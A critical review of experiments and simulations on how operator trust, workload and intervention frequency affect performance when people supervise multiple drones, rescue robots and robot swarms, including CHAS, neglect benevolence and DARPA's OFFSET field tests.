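Clare got a better result among the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week. Those who had read unfavourable comments covered 66.0% of the area on average, compared with 59.6% for those who had read favourable ones. This difference of 6.4 percentage points was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). In his abstract, Clare describes it as a 10% improvement, which is relative to the lower figure.

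It also rests on few people. Five gamers read the unfavourable comments and six the favourable ones, and each flew two missions. Clare had reasons to look at gamers separately, because they worked faster than the others and were unevenly split between the chart groups. But his predictions were for operators in general, and they failed for the full group of 48. They succeeded for a subgroup that he chose to examine after finding nothing in the overall comparison.

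Clare points out that all three of his predictions for coverage lie within one standard error of the gamers' results. But he based them on the assumption that, compared with no comments, unfavourable comments would lower initial trust by 23% and favourable ones would raise it by 12%. Among the gamers, favourable comments raised trust by about 23%, and unfavourable ones had no significant effect. Because the simulation predicted coverage closely from the wrong changes in trust, the match supports it less strongly than it seems to. It is also unclear whether distrust helped the group given unfavourable comments or excessive trust held back the group given favourable ones.

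The gamers' behaviour fits the part of Clare's theory in which more intervention helps. Gamers who read unfavourable comments created more search tasks (p = 0.036) and replanned more often (p = 0.015) than those who read favourable ones. Their utilization was not significantly higher, apparently because they judged plans faster. Among the other 30 participants, the comments changed neither behaviour nor coverage.

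These operators had spare capacity, and they intervened more and searched better. The result therefore does not test the harmful side of the curve, where an operator is already near the limit and more intervention lowers performance. That side would have remained untested even if every prediction had been confirmed, because CHAS had predicted higher coverage with lower trust in every comparison. To test it, Clare would have needed a group so distrustful or so heavily loaded that the simulation predicted worse searching from more intervention.

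### Mistakes and missions below the baseline

One result does suggest harm. Operators destroyed a target they should have left alone in 14 of the 96 missions, and 11 of those 14 were run by people who had read unfavourable comments. This group also took 61% longer to answer one chat question, and 46% longer to answer another, than people who had read favourable comments. Clare thinks they probably had less attention to spare and so missed or misunderstood the rules about when to attack.

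The mistakes are weak evidence that distrust caused overload. Three other measures of response time showed no difference between the groups, and the people who had read unfavourable comments were not significantly busier. Their trust was also not significantly lower than that of people who had read nothing, even though the other two groups together accounted for only three of the missions with mistakes. Because each person flew twice, the 11 missions could have come from as few as six people. The mistakes are still a good reason to measure more than area covered.

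Sixteen of the 96 missions also covered less area than the 56.2% in the obedient operator's mission. Some operators may well have made the search worse than it would have been without them, but an unlucky search can cover less area than that single mission did even if the operator's interventions helped. Low coverage also does not show whether the operator intervened too much or too little.

Operators in the 17 best search missions started with fairly low trust in the scheduler, and it stayed low, while those in the 15 worst started with more trust and gradually lost it. Clare suggests that the second group realised too late that they needed to intervene. If so, they did badly because they intervened too little early on, which is the opposite of the overload loop.

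### What the Australian replication adds

In 2019, Wang and Kosowski replicated CHAS and obtained outputs similar to the original's. They did the same with a second model from MIT, which deals with long, quiet shifts. This makes it unlikely that Clare's results come from a programming error or a step he didn't describe. But the CHAS replication involved no new operators, and an accurate copy of the model would reproduce any error in its overload curve.

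They warn that the numbers in the equations are specific to the simulator trials the developers used to fit them, and recommend the equations to other modellers only as a starting point. They also note that the publications they reviewed come essentially from one group at MIT. A more demanding replication would have a different laboratory fix the settings in advance, run new operators on another system, and compare the results with the predictions.

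### Recent studies of trust and workload

More recent experiments have measured some of the links in the loop separately. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies to them. The software recommended flight paths, and the experimenters switched between good and poor recommendations every three minutes. Missions with eight drones covered a larger area but had significantly worse rescue outcomes. When operators reported high trust, they were more likely to act in ways that reflected it, such as following a recommendation. Trust thus went with less intervention, and higher workload went with worse performance, which is consistent with the loop. But the experimenters set the workload, so the study does not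 show that distrust creates it.

People may also intervene without losing trust. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested software that had learned in simulation when to alert an operator. Compared with fixed-threshold alerts, the learned alerts interrupted people less often, lowered their workload and improved performance, while trust did not differ significantly. Participants mostly decided to intervene when they saw a robot stop, slow down or return to ground it had already explored. Poor performance can apparently prompt intervention directly, so CHAS may give trust too large a role. The study does not isolate the effect of fewer interruptions, because the learned alerts also came at better moments.

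CHAS has no direct link from workload back to trust, and the evidence for one is mixed. If heavy workload lowers trust, an overloaded operator will want to intervene even more, which would strengthen the vicious circle. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) found that workload rose and trust fell when operators no longer worked in the same place, but the change in working conditions could have caused both. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), which concerns robot arms, found a moderate negative correlation between workload and trust (r = −0.49). Yet its participants trusted the system slightly more with a joystick than with a touchscreen, even though the joystick was more demanding.

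*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports the opposite result, with people trusting a robot more during high-load tasks than during low-load ones. The difference in their own trust ratings was only just significant (p = 0.0494), but a game that measured trust through behaviour showed a difference in the same direction. If vehicle operators react like this, the vicious circle will weaken, but Hartzler and colleagues warn that a heavily loaded operator may instead come to rely on an untrustworthy system.

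## Two operators and 24 search-and-rescue robots

Clare's operators could not steer a vehicle, so an operator who distrusted the scheduler could only give it more instructions. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012), operators could take over a robot and drive it by hand. Each of the 24 pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots that searched a building for 34 victims, in three 25-minute trials. The building stayed the same across trials, but the victims' locations changed. In half the pairs, each operator had 12 robots, while in the other half the two operators shared all 24.

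The robots explored by themselves unless an operator steered them. Operators watched small images from the robots' cameras. When a victim appeared in one, they selected that robot, steered it until the victim was back in view, and marked the victim's position on a map. They could also steer a robot to send it somewhere new, so a count of how often operators steered robots includes both marking victims and redirecting the search.

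### Why operators took the controls

Although the robots could explore on their own, operators spent most of each 1,500-second trial steering them. Operators with their own 12 robots steered for an average of 1,167 seconds, and those who shared robots steered for an average of 1,055.

Steering time also rose from trial to trial (p < 0.001). In interviews afterwards, many participants said they could not trust the path-planning software because robots kept returning to places they had already explored and left others unexplored. Gao and colleagues conclude in their 2013 analysis of the data that operators intervened more because they lost trust over the course of the trials.

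The operators had some reason to be annoyed by the robots' backtracking, though perhaps less than they thought. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), explain that each robot looked for the path likely to yield the most new information. That path could lead back over known ground, although the software gave no credit for visiting a place twice. Some of the backtracking may have been the robots' route to unexplored rooms. Even so, pairs that steered the robots for longer tended to explore more of the building (r = 0.43).

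Participants gave distrust as a reason for stepping in, which is more direct evidence for that link in Clare's loop than his satisfaction ratings. But nobody measured trust during the trials, and practice could have produced the same rise. The number of victims found varied with trial order, which the experimenters attributed to learning. By the third trial, participants had practised steering and knew the building, so steering would have been more worthwhile even if their opinion of the software had not changed.

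Operators who find more victims also have to steer more to mark them, but this probably explains only part of the total steering time. Pairs found about 23 victims in their best conditions, or between 11 and 12 per operator. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, selecting a robot and marking a victim took about 35 seconds. At that speed, marking would take less than seven of the 18 or 19 minutes that operators spent steering.

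More experience does not always lead people to intervene more. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched one simulated robot explore tunnels and could intervene only once per mission. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Only five participants were experienced, and a single intervention per mission cannot cause overload. Still, the contrast suggests that users learn to wait when they have seen a robot recover, but may not when they have seen 24 robots neglect the same rooms.

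### Three groups of trials

To find out whether the extra steering helped, Gao and colleagues counted steering actions per minute in 144 trials, treating each operator's part in a session as one trial. They smoothed the counts over five-minute periods and used a statistical method to sort the trials into six groups with similar patterns. They excluded three groups that contained only seven trials in total. The remaining three differed in how often operators steered.

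Operators in the low-steering group found significantly fewer victims than the others (p < 0.001). The medium and high groups did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, although the high group steered much more often. Operators in the groups that steered more also reported more time pressure on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

In this case, more intervention seems to help at first and then stop helping. The results do not show a decline, because the difference between the medium and high groups was not significant and is consistent with either a small loss or a small gain.

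The questionnaire results offer only limited support for overload as the reason. Overall workload did not differ between the three groups. It was also almost uncorrelated with the total time an operator spent steering (r = −0.004), although operators who steered longer reported more mental demand (r = 0.37).

The analysis also appears to count the victims that each operator found rather than the pair's total. In a pair that shared its robots, a victim marked by one partner was no longer available to the other, so an operator who steered little may have found few victims because a busier partner got to them first. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2012 that an operator's steering time was only weakly related to the number of victims that operator found (r = 0.19), and that a pair's combined steering time was not related to the pair's total. These figures use time, while the groups are based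 on the number of actions, so they do not contradict the group result. But they make it doubtful that getting the low group to steer more would have saved many more victims.

Some of the extra steering may also have made the pairs' marks more accurate, a separate benefit from finding more victims. Pairs that steered for longer deleted fewer of their own marks (r = −0.33), probably because they had driven the robots closer before marking.

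### Other reasons for returns to level off

Either overload or a shortage of victims would explain why the high group gained nothing from its extra steering. The 2012 paper lists the fixed number of victims as a weakness of the experiment, since each victim found makes the next one harder to find and a faster team's advantage may never show in the final count. Clare's later simulation of the experiment suggests how strong this effect could be. It gives each operator 17 victims and assumes that the robots alone would uncover them at a rate of 0.011 per second, multiplied by the share still unfound. Over 25 minutes, that yields 10.6 victims. Doubling the speed yields 14.6 and tripling it yields 16.1, so the second increase adds less than half as much as the first even though nobody is overloaded. In the experiment, however, about a third of the victims were still unfound even in the best conditions,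 so the shortage would have reduced the benefit of extra steering without removing it.

Attention is another possible limit. An operator who is driving one robot through a doorway is not scanning the other cameras, and in a pair that shares its robots, the other 23 may go unwatched unless the partner is looking. In pairs with separate robots and no reminders, operators took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim after it appeared on a camera. Steering causes this kind of delay, but it need not involve overload, because a relaxed operator who is absorbed in one robot will miss just as much.

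The experimenters had tried to prevent such fixation. In one of each pair's three trials, the software beeped and displayed a message suggesting a move to another robot whenever an operator had spent more than 30 seconds on one. In another, it also switched the operator to a different robot five seconds later. In both of these trials, operators steered in shorter and more frequent bouts, averaging 22 seconds with forced switches and 29 with suggestions. The number of victims found did not change significantly.

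Among pairs with separate robots, victims waited 129 seconds with forced switches and 88 with suggestions. Fixation was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Forced switches break it up, but the operator then has to work out where the new robot is and what it is doing.

The reminders also complicate the comparison between the medium and high groups. They made operators steer more often but not for longer in total, and the grouping was based on how often operators acted. Some trials may therefore have been placed in the high group because the reminders split long bouts of steering into short ones. An operator in such a trial might well feel rushed and find no more victims than anyone else, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found. Their paper does not give the mix of reminder conditions in each group. Apart from the reminders, operators chose how much to steer, so differences in skill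 could also explain the results.

An earlier experiment comes closer to showing that too much manual control does harm. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), Lewis, Lee and colleagues also gave pairs of operators 24 robots, but compared robots that planned their own paths with robots that needed an operator to set their waypoints. Pairs did better when the robots planned for themselves, although the operators may have been less aware of the situation. However, a robot that cannot plan stands idle when nobody attends to it, whereas a robot in the 2012 experiment kept searching, so the result is only weak evidence about operators who choose to steer too often.

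### Two accounts of the same trust

To explain the three groups, Gao and colleagues used their simpler model related to CHAS, which includes trust and overload loops. Between groups, they changed only the operator's initial trust in the software and how slowly that trust changed. The simulated final number of victims found was within 2.3% of the real average for every group.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Gao and colleagues picked both settings to make the simulation fit. Trust determines steering in the model, so giving the busiest group an initial trust of 15% comes close to building in the result that these operators steered a lot. The simulation was worse at matching changes in steering during a trial, with an R-squared of 0.81 for the medium group, 0.41 for the high group and 0.20 for the low group. The low group's steering hardly varied, so there was little to explain.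 Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have worked and that a good fit to one set of data does not validate a model.

In his thesis a few months later, Clare fitted CHAS to the same three groups with completely different trust settings and got within 1.2% of the final number of victims. A longer time in the table means trust changes more slowly.

| Steering | Initial trust, Gao and colleagues | Time for trust to change | Initial trust, Clare | Time for trust to change |
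|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5,400 seconds | 80% | 10,000 seconds |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 seconds | 80% | 466 seconds |
| High | 15% | 1,800 seconds | 80% | 165 seconds |

In the first account, the busiest operators distrusted the software before the trial began, and their trust could change only slowly during its 25 minutes. In the second, they started with as much trust as everyone else but could lose most of it within a few minutes. Better training beforehand might help operators who arrive distrustful. If trust instead collapses once the robots start moving, a designer would do better to improve the path planning or show operators why a robot is turning back. Both simulations reproduce the number of victims found, so we can't use that number to tell which account is right.

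To fit the data, Clare also had to assume that the busiest group took 240 seconds to notice a change in the search, compared with 30 seconds for the others. It is hard to see why the people slowest to notice how the search was going would be quickest to change their minds about the software. This delay may be an artefact of the fitting, like the unrealistic expectations in his model of the drone missions.

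Measuring trust would have helped to choose between the two accounts. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used questionnaires to measure the trust of 51 people who supervised a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors and chose how widely the robots spread out. They then grouped people by how their trust responded to performance, whereas the 2013 simulations grouped operators by their steering and inferred trust from that. Their model also lets trust fall faster than it recovers. Both 2013 simulations use the same speed for both, so an operator who loses trust quickly also regains it quickly.

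The evidence for overload in the simulations is indirect too. Nobody had recorded utilization, so Clare substituted the share of the trial that operators spent steering. In his simulation, the high group was past the point of overload for almost the whole trial. The average operator in the experiment, however, steered for 70% to 78% of the time. By that measure, many operators in the medium group were presumably also past the 70% warning level, so it is unclear why overload would have held back only the high group.

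Both simulations replace the pair with a single operator. Clare did this by halving the number of victims, which is a fair approximation when each person has 12 robots but a poor one when the pair shares all 24. Pairs that shared robots talked for about three minutes per trial, while the other pairs talked for less than one. The sharing pairs also reported lower workload (p = 0.042) and found about as many victims. When one partner fell behind, the other could take over some of the work, which a model with one operator cannot represent.

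The 2014 paper by Gao and colleagues includes a simulation with two operators. It treats victims appearing on cameras as customers in a queue and has no variable for trust. Its numbers of victims found, victims missed and marking errors did not differ significantly from those of the real pairs in any condition. A simulation can therefore reproduce the number of victims a pair finds without assuming anything about trust, although this one did not try to predict how often operators would decide to steer.

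## Robot swarms that perform worse when commanded too often

Too many commands can lower a robot swarm's performance even when the operator is well rested and has nothing else to do, because of the way the robots coordinate. Each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as moving in the same direction as they do, rather than instructions from a central planner. The group's behaviour emerges from many of these small adjustments. After a command, the robots need time to adjust to one another, and a second command that arrives too soon interrupts them.

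Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University named this property neglect benevolence, meaning that the swarm performs better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Neglect tolerance, which is used to estimate fan-out, is based on the opposite assumption, that a robot's performance only declines while nobody attends to it. A system can have both properties. For example, a flock might need 20 seconds to settle after a turn, and then leave its search area unless the operator turns it again within two minutes, so a command can come too early or too late.

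### Forty robots and a slow radio link

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, and each robot had a sensing range of only 4 metres, so a scattered swarm could drive past targets without finding them.

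Operators could stop the swarm or give it a heading. Each robot set off in the wrong direction, often by tens of degrees, because of errors in its own estimate of direction. Every two seconds it averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. If an operator sends three neighbouring robots north, they might set off 40° left of north, 10° left and 20° right. In the two seconds before they average their headings, the outermost two can drift up to a metre apart. Averaging then turns all three to 10° left, so they travel together, though slightly off course. A new heading brings the errors back, and several in quick succession can carry a robot out of its neighbours' range.

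A third command switched on spacing rules, which pushed robots apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and pulled them together if they were more than 3 metres apart. The operator had to choose when to use it, because moving the robots into position disturbed their estimates of one another's headings.

Each person completed three missions. One had no communication delay. In another, messages took 10 seconds each way, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The third had the same delay plus a predictive display, which showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept going. The experimenters also measured connectivity, a number that is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the robots become more closely linked.

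| Mission | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

With the delay, operators tended to wait to see the effect of one heading before giving another. They gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected (p < 0.001), which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. But the operators found fewer targets than without the delay (p = 0.021). The better connectivity evidently did not make up for having to steer by a picture that was 10 seconds old.

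The predictive display removed much of that handicap, so it allows a fairer comparison. With the display, operators working under a delay found about as many targets as they did without one (p = 0.467), again with about a third fewer commands (p = 0.052). The extra commands in the mission without a delay therefore seem to have achieved little. This suggests that more intervention stopped helping, but does not show that it did harm. In the lecture *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016), one of the researchers, cites the experiment as showing that delaying human input could improve performance. The delay did improve connectivity, but the mission's purpose was to find targets.

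The spacing command makes it even harder to blame the number of commands for poor performance, because telling a swarm to close up can apparently repair some of the damage done by telling it to turn. Operators who followed most of their headings with the spacing command had better-connected swarms (p = 0.043), although the swarms strayed further from the intended heading (p = 0.011). Operators who seldom used it let the robots reach agreement on 74% of their headings, but their swarms swept less ground with the required six robots (p = 0.040). Neither group found more targets, and a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), describes the two strategies as equally successful.

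### Finding the best moment

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Their definition uses equations for how the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as the time needed to reach a goal, one human input, and the operator's goal states. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the input then makes performance worse than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

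According to Sycara, the group proved that all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence, meaning that waiting before giving a command can improve performance. In such a system, the robots settle by themselves, the rules governing their motion stay the same over time, and doubling every robot's distance from its place doubles its speed. The theorem only requires that waiting help in at least one state, so it does not imply that an operator should usually wait.

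If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the best moment is the one that minimises

total time = waiting time + time to settle into the new formation from wherever the robots are by then

A small example with invented numbers shows how waiting can save time. Four robots stand in a row, 1 and 3 metres to either side of a centre line. They have just received an order to spread out to 10 and 30 metres. Then the operator's plans change, and the robots should form two pairs, with the inner robots at 5 metres and the outer ones at 12. Each robot moves at a speed, per second, of 10% of its remaining distance, and the formation is complete when every robot is within 0.1 metres of its place. Once the operator sends the new order,

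settling time = 10 seconds × ln(largest remaining distance ÷ 0.1 metres)

| Wait before the new order | Inner and outer positions by then | Largest remaining distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 3 metres | 9 metres | 45 seconds |
| 4.5 seconds | 4.3 and 12.8 metres | 0.8 metres | 25 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 5.5 and 16.6 metres | 4.6 metres | 45 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 8.0 and 24.0 metres | 12.0 metres | 63 seconds |

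Waiting 4.5 seconds before giving the order saves 20 seconds, but waiting 7 seconds saves nothing. If the operator needed the new formation within 30 seconds, only a delayed order would meet the deadline. Sycara reports that the group demonstrated such deadlines for swarms too.

Waiting helps here because the old order moves the robots towards their new places faster than the new order would. The outer robots start at 2.7 metres per second under the old order, but would start at 0.9 under the new one. If the old order had been to bunch together, waiting would have moved them the wrong way. If the robots drove at full speed until they arrived, it would be best to send the new order at once. A designer may therefore be able to remove some neglect benevolence by changing how the robots move, instead of asking the operator to wait.

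Robots in a real swarm also respond to their neighbours, so the equations are longer, and a badly timed command can do more than waste time. In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but with a delayed command they all did. In another, a change of formation, the best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Thome (2014), in a project also called *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, applied the calculation to a few small wheeled robots that were moving into a square when the operator wanted a line. The project showed that the method works on physical robots but did not measure how much time it saves.

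The definition concerns the timing of a single command, but it also applies to frequent commands because each one can unsettle the swarm again. A swarm that needs 20 seconds to settle will never do so if the operator gives it a new heading every five seconds. But two small corrections might disturb the swarm less than one sharp turn, so the number of commands is only a rough guide to the disruption they cause.

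### Learning when to wait

Few operators could solve such equations during a mission. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested whether people can learn the timing from experience. Participants chose when to divert a swarm to a new formation while it was still moving into another, and the experimenters compared their choices with the best possible time. Participants learned to choose times close to the best one.

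The right moment is hard to see because people recognise a group most easily when its members move alike, and robots changing formation move in different directions and at different speeds. Sycara suggests a display that would help operators recognise when the swarm's current course passes closest to the course they want. In the example with four robots, it might plot the largest distance that any robot still has to go to its new place. This distance falls for about 4.5 seconds and then rises, so the operator could send the order as it stops falling. In the 2015 experiment, displays could improve performance by showing the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree.

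The task required a single well-timed input, which is easier than timing several while answering messages and identifying targets. An overloaded operator could miss the best moment, even after learning to recognise it. The two sources of harm may then combine, as overload leads to badly timed commands that unsettle the swarm.

Software could help where nobody has exact equations for the swarm. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating how much a swarm would benefit from being left alone, based on the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm follows its heading and how well it holds together. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the defence, Nagavalli's doctoral thesis includes an algorithm that chooses the order and duration of certain swarm behaviours, so the operator specifies the goals and leaves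 the timing to the software.

### How strongly an operator should steer

The strength of a command matters as well as its timing. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, studied this at Brigham Young University with a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees looking for a nest. The aim is for the swarm to choose the best site. Robots leave a hub, inspect sites and return to recruit others to the good ones. When enough of them favour one site, the whole swarm moves there. The operator can attract robots by placing beacons on a map.

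Thirty-six people each supervised 100 robots in three missions of up to 16 minutes. Twelve people could place eight beacons at a time, and twelve could place only one. The other twelve could also place only one, but software limited how many robots the beacon could call out of the hub. Each person had one mission with an accurate map, one with a map that left out the best site, and one with a map that showed the wrong quality for most or all sites. The table shows how many of the 12 missions for each combination of beacon condition and map ended with the swarm choosing the best site.

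| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon with limiting software | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 of 36 |

When the map was accurate, people with eight beacons did worse than people with one. In four of their six failures, the swarm had not settled on any site when time ran out, which never happened to people with one beacon and an accurate map. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could prevent agreement by constantly placing beacons, even on a single site. This resembles neglect benevolence, because the robots might have reached a decision if the operator had left them alone.

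When the map was wrong or incomplete, eight beacons worked better because people who had them explored more and checked the map's information. The best amount of influence depended on how much the operator knew (p = 0.024 for the interaction), while influence by itself had no significant effect (p = 0.29). The difference between 6 and 11 successes with an accurate map was not significant on its own either, so the experiment offers some evidence, but not proof, that too much influence does harm.

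Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 simulated runs, and all three groups of operators did better overall. The people with eight beacons and an accurate map succeeded half the time. Their extra influence may have made them less helpful than they could have been, but there is no sign that the swarm would have done better alone.

The limiting software performed best in tests with a simulated operator that updated its beliefs as the robots reported back. The swarm chose the best site 63% of the time with the software, compared with 42% with one unrestricted beacon and 46% with eight. With human operators, the software performed worst of the three. People with eight beacons placed about 20 a minute, although they could have placed 67, so many of them were already holding back. The software also gave its users too little influence to break a tie when the robots were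 split between two similar sites. *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Ashcraft, 2019) still argues for a middle level of influence, but a designer would have to find that level by testing with real operators.

A command can also do harm because it is wrong. In a simulation by Ashcraft and colleagues, the best site lay behind traps that the operator did not know about. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when beacons only redirected those already exploring, but at least 80% when stronger beacons also called robots out of the hub. A weaker command would have saved those robots, but a longer wait or a lighter workload would not have.

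An operator should not always wait before correcting a swarm. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), a person corrected a system that had mistaken a bottle of disinfectant for a fire extinguisher, and ordered a repair when a robot found a leaking container. Such interventions supply a missing fact or start a specific job. They need not disrupt the other robots, and waiting would presumably make the leak worse.

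### Adding the effect to CHAS

Clare also ran a variant of CHAS for vehicles that need time to settle. He replaced the curve for the value of search tasks, which levelled off, with a bell-shaped one. The new curve gives about the same values as the original at low and moderate rates but falls below zero at high rates.

He then varied the operator's initial trust from 0 to 100%, as he had in the standard model. At high trust, operators mostly left the vehicles alone and the two versions gave the same results. Performance in the variant dropped sharply below 50%, where the simulated operators created 5.25 search tasks every two minutes, enough to make human value added negative. In the standard model, operators with initial trust between 25% and 50% searched best. Distrust that helps with one kind of vehicle could therefore harm performance with another.

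The position of the drop has no empirical basis, because Clare drew the curve "purely for demonstration purposes". He suggests that data on how long the algorithms need to stabilise could replace it. The run shows what would happen if swarms responded this way, but it does not establish 5.25 commands as a limit for any real system.

Simulated performance stopped falling once trust was below 30%, which Clare identifies as a flaw. Operators with trust this low had an average utilization near or above 70%, and CHAS reduces the effect of an overloaded operator's search tasks, even when that effect is harmful. In a real swarm, a hurried and useless command would still disturb the robots, so performance should keep falling.

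Clare would prefer to model the disruption as a separate reinforcing loop:

poor performance → less trust → more commands → less time to settle → poorer performance

Even an operator with a light workload could keep this loop going by reacting to every sign of disorder in the swarm, including disorder caused by the previous command. Whether operators do this is still unknown. The foraging and honeybee experiments varied the communication delay, the map and the operator's influence, but they did not make a swarm perform badly to test whether people would then command it more often.

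### Telling disruption from overload

If a busy operator issued commands less often, the swarm would have longer to settle and the operator would have less to do. Either change could improve performance, so an experimenter has to vary one without the other to find out why performance had been poor.

One way is to lengthen the interval between commands for a rested operator who has no other duties. If the swarm then does better, the more frequent commands were probably disrupting it, since the operator already had attention to spare. The opposite test keeps the timing of the commands the same and removes other work, such as answering messages. If performance improves, the operator had been short of attention and was presumably choosing worse commands as a result.

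A computer could improve the first test by sending a simulated swarm the same series of headings at different rates. Software does not get tired or distracted, so overload could not explain a worse result at the faster rate. The experimenter would still have to check what else changed with the rate. In the MIT replanning experiment, for example, more frequent prompts also changed how soon vehicles received other tasks.

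A swarm's complexity can also divert an operator's attention or narrow it to one part of the scene, according to *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025). But a manager who responds by taking away the operator's other duties may make disruption worse, because an operator who distrusts the swarm will then have more time to send it commands.

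## Overload with two drones and with a hundred

The number of vehicles is a poor guide to when an operator will be overloaded. In a 2021 study, most operators made serious mistakes once they had more than one drone. In field exercises the same year, a single commander directed a swarm of about a hundred robots, and only about 3% of workload estimates reached overload. The results are compatible because the jobs differed in much more than the number of vehicles.

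### Four drones with failing engines

*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021), a research poster from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how six operators coped with four simulated ScanEagles, which are small surveillance drones. In one scenario, the operator checked and launched the aircraft one after another, and each had an emergency at a different time. In another, engines failed, and the operator had to decide which aircraft to recover first while keeping them all out of each other's way. A third scenario combined two engine failures with two aircraft climbing out of control. In a fourth, all four aircraft had a critical or catastrophic emergency.

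Five of the six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one drone. Other errors included a collision, aircraft left in uncleared airspace, and faults that operators misdiagnosed or never noticed. Operators said they had trouble handling two or more faults at once and avoiding tunnel vision while dealing with one. Their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were larger when they managed more than one aircraft.

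McGuire and Monarrez conclude that ScanEagle operators are not yet ready to control several aircraft each. That seems right for emergencies like these, but the study does not show that a second drone is enough to overload an operator. Each extra aircraft could bring its own emergency, so the number of faults rose with the number of drones. Pupils also widen with alarm, which an engine failure might well cause. The scenario with uncontrolled climbs forced operators to choose between preventing an airspace violation and dealing with another emergency, so some violations may have resulted from a sensible choice.

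The sample is also tiny, so five out of six is statistically compatible with a true rate from 36% to nearly 100%. The poster does not separate errors made with two drones from those made with four.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested robot swarms in mock towns at army training sites under a programme called Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives, and then had to find and secure a valuable target. Some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it. The commander could not see the real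 swarm and followed it through a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots in a three-dimensional model of the town.

On the main days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way. The vehicles did not all move at once. On 16 November, 74 of the 91 real vehicles left the launch area in the first 35 minutes.

One person gave the swarm its orders, but many others helped by swapping batteries, watching for danger in the launch area, running the software that passed on the orders, and telling the commander what to do next. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work at the computers among a commander, an operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. A ratio of a hundred robots per commander therefore means far fewer robots per member of staff.

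Adams and her co-authors firmly answer yes to the question in their title. Their evidence comes from two commanders who took turns and had both helped develop the system over the previous four years. It shows that experts can do the job, but not how a newly trained soldier or firefighter would manage.

### Where the 3% comes from

The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. It added a value for visual workload and put the total on a scale up to 100, counting 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) reached that level. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

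At one estimate every five seconds, this amounts to about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. Those hours include quiet periods, such as more than half an hour in one shift when network failures kept every vehicle on the ground.

The sensors also did not measure visual workload, which was probably the largest part of the job. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. If the commander suddenly had too much to look at, the estimate would rise only if their voice, heart rate or another reading changed too. The software's other settings came from the same single-drone task. Stress made the estimate too high, because it raised heart rate and breathing, which the software counted as physical work. The true share of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

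Commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, but their ratings did not match the estimates. Across the 12 shifts, the average ratings and average estimates were almost uncorrelated (−0.11), and the shift with the highest average estimate had the lowest average rating. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to how hard the commanders were working.

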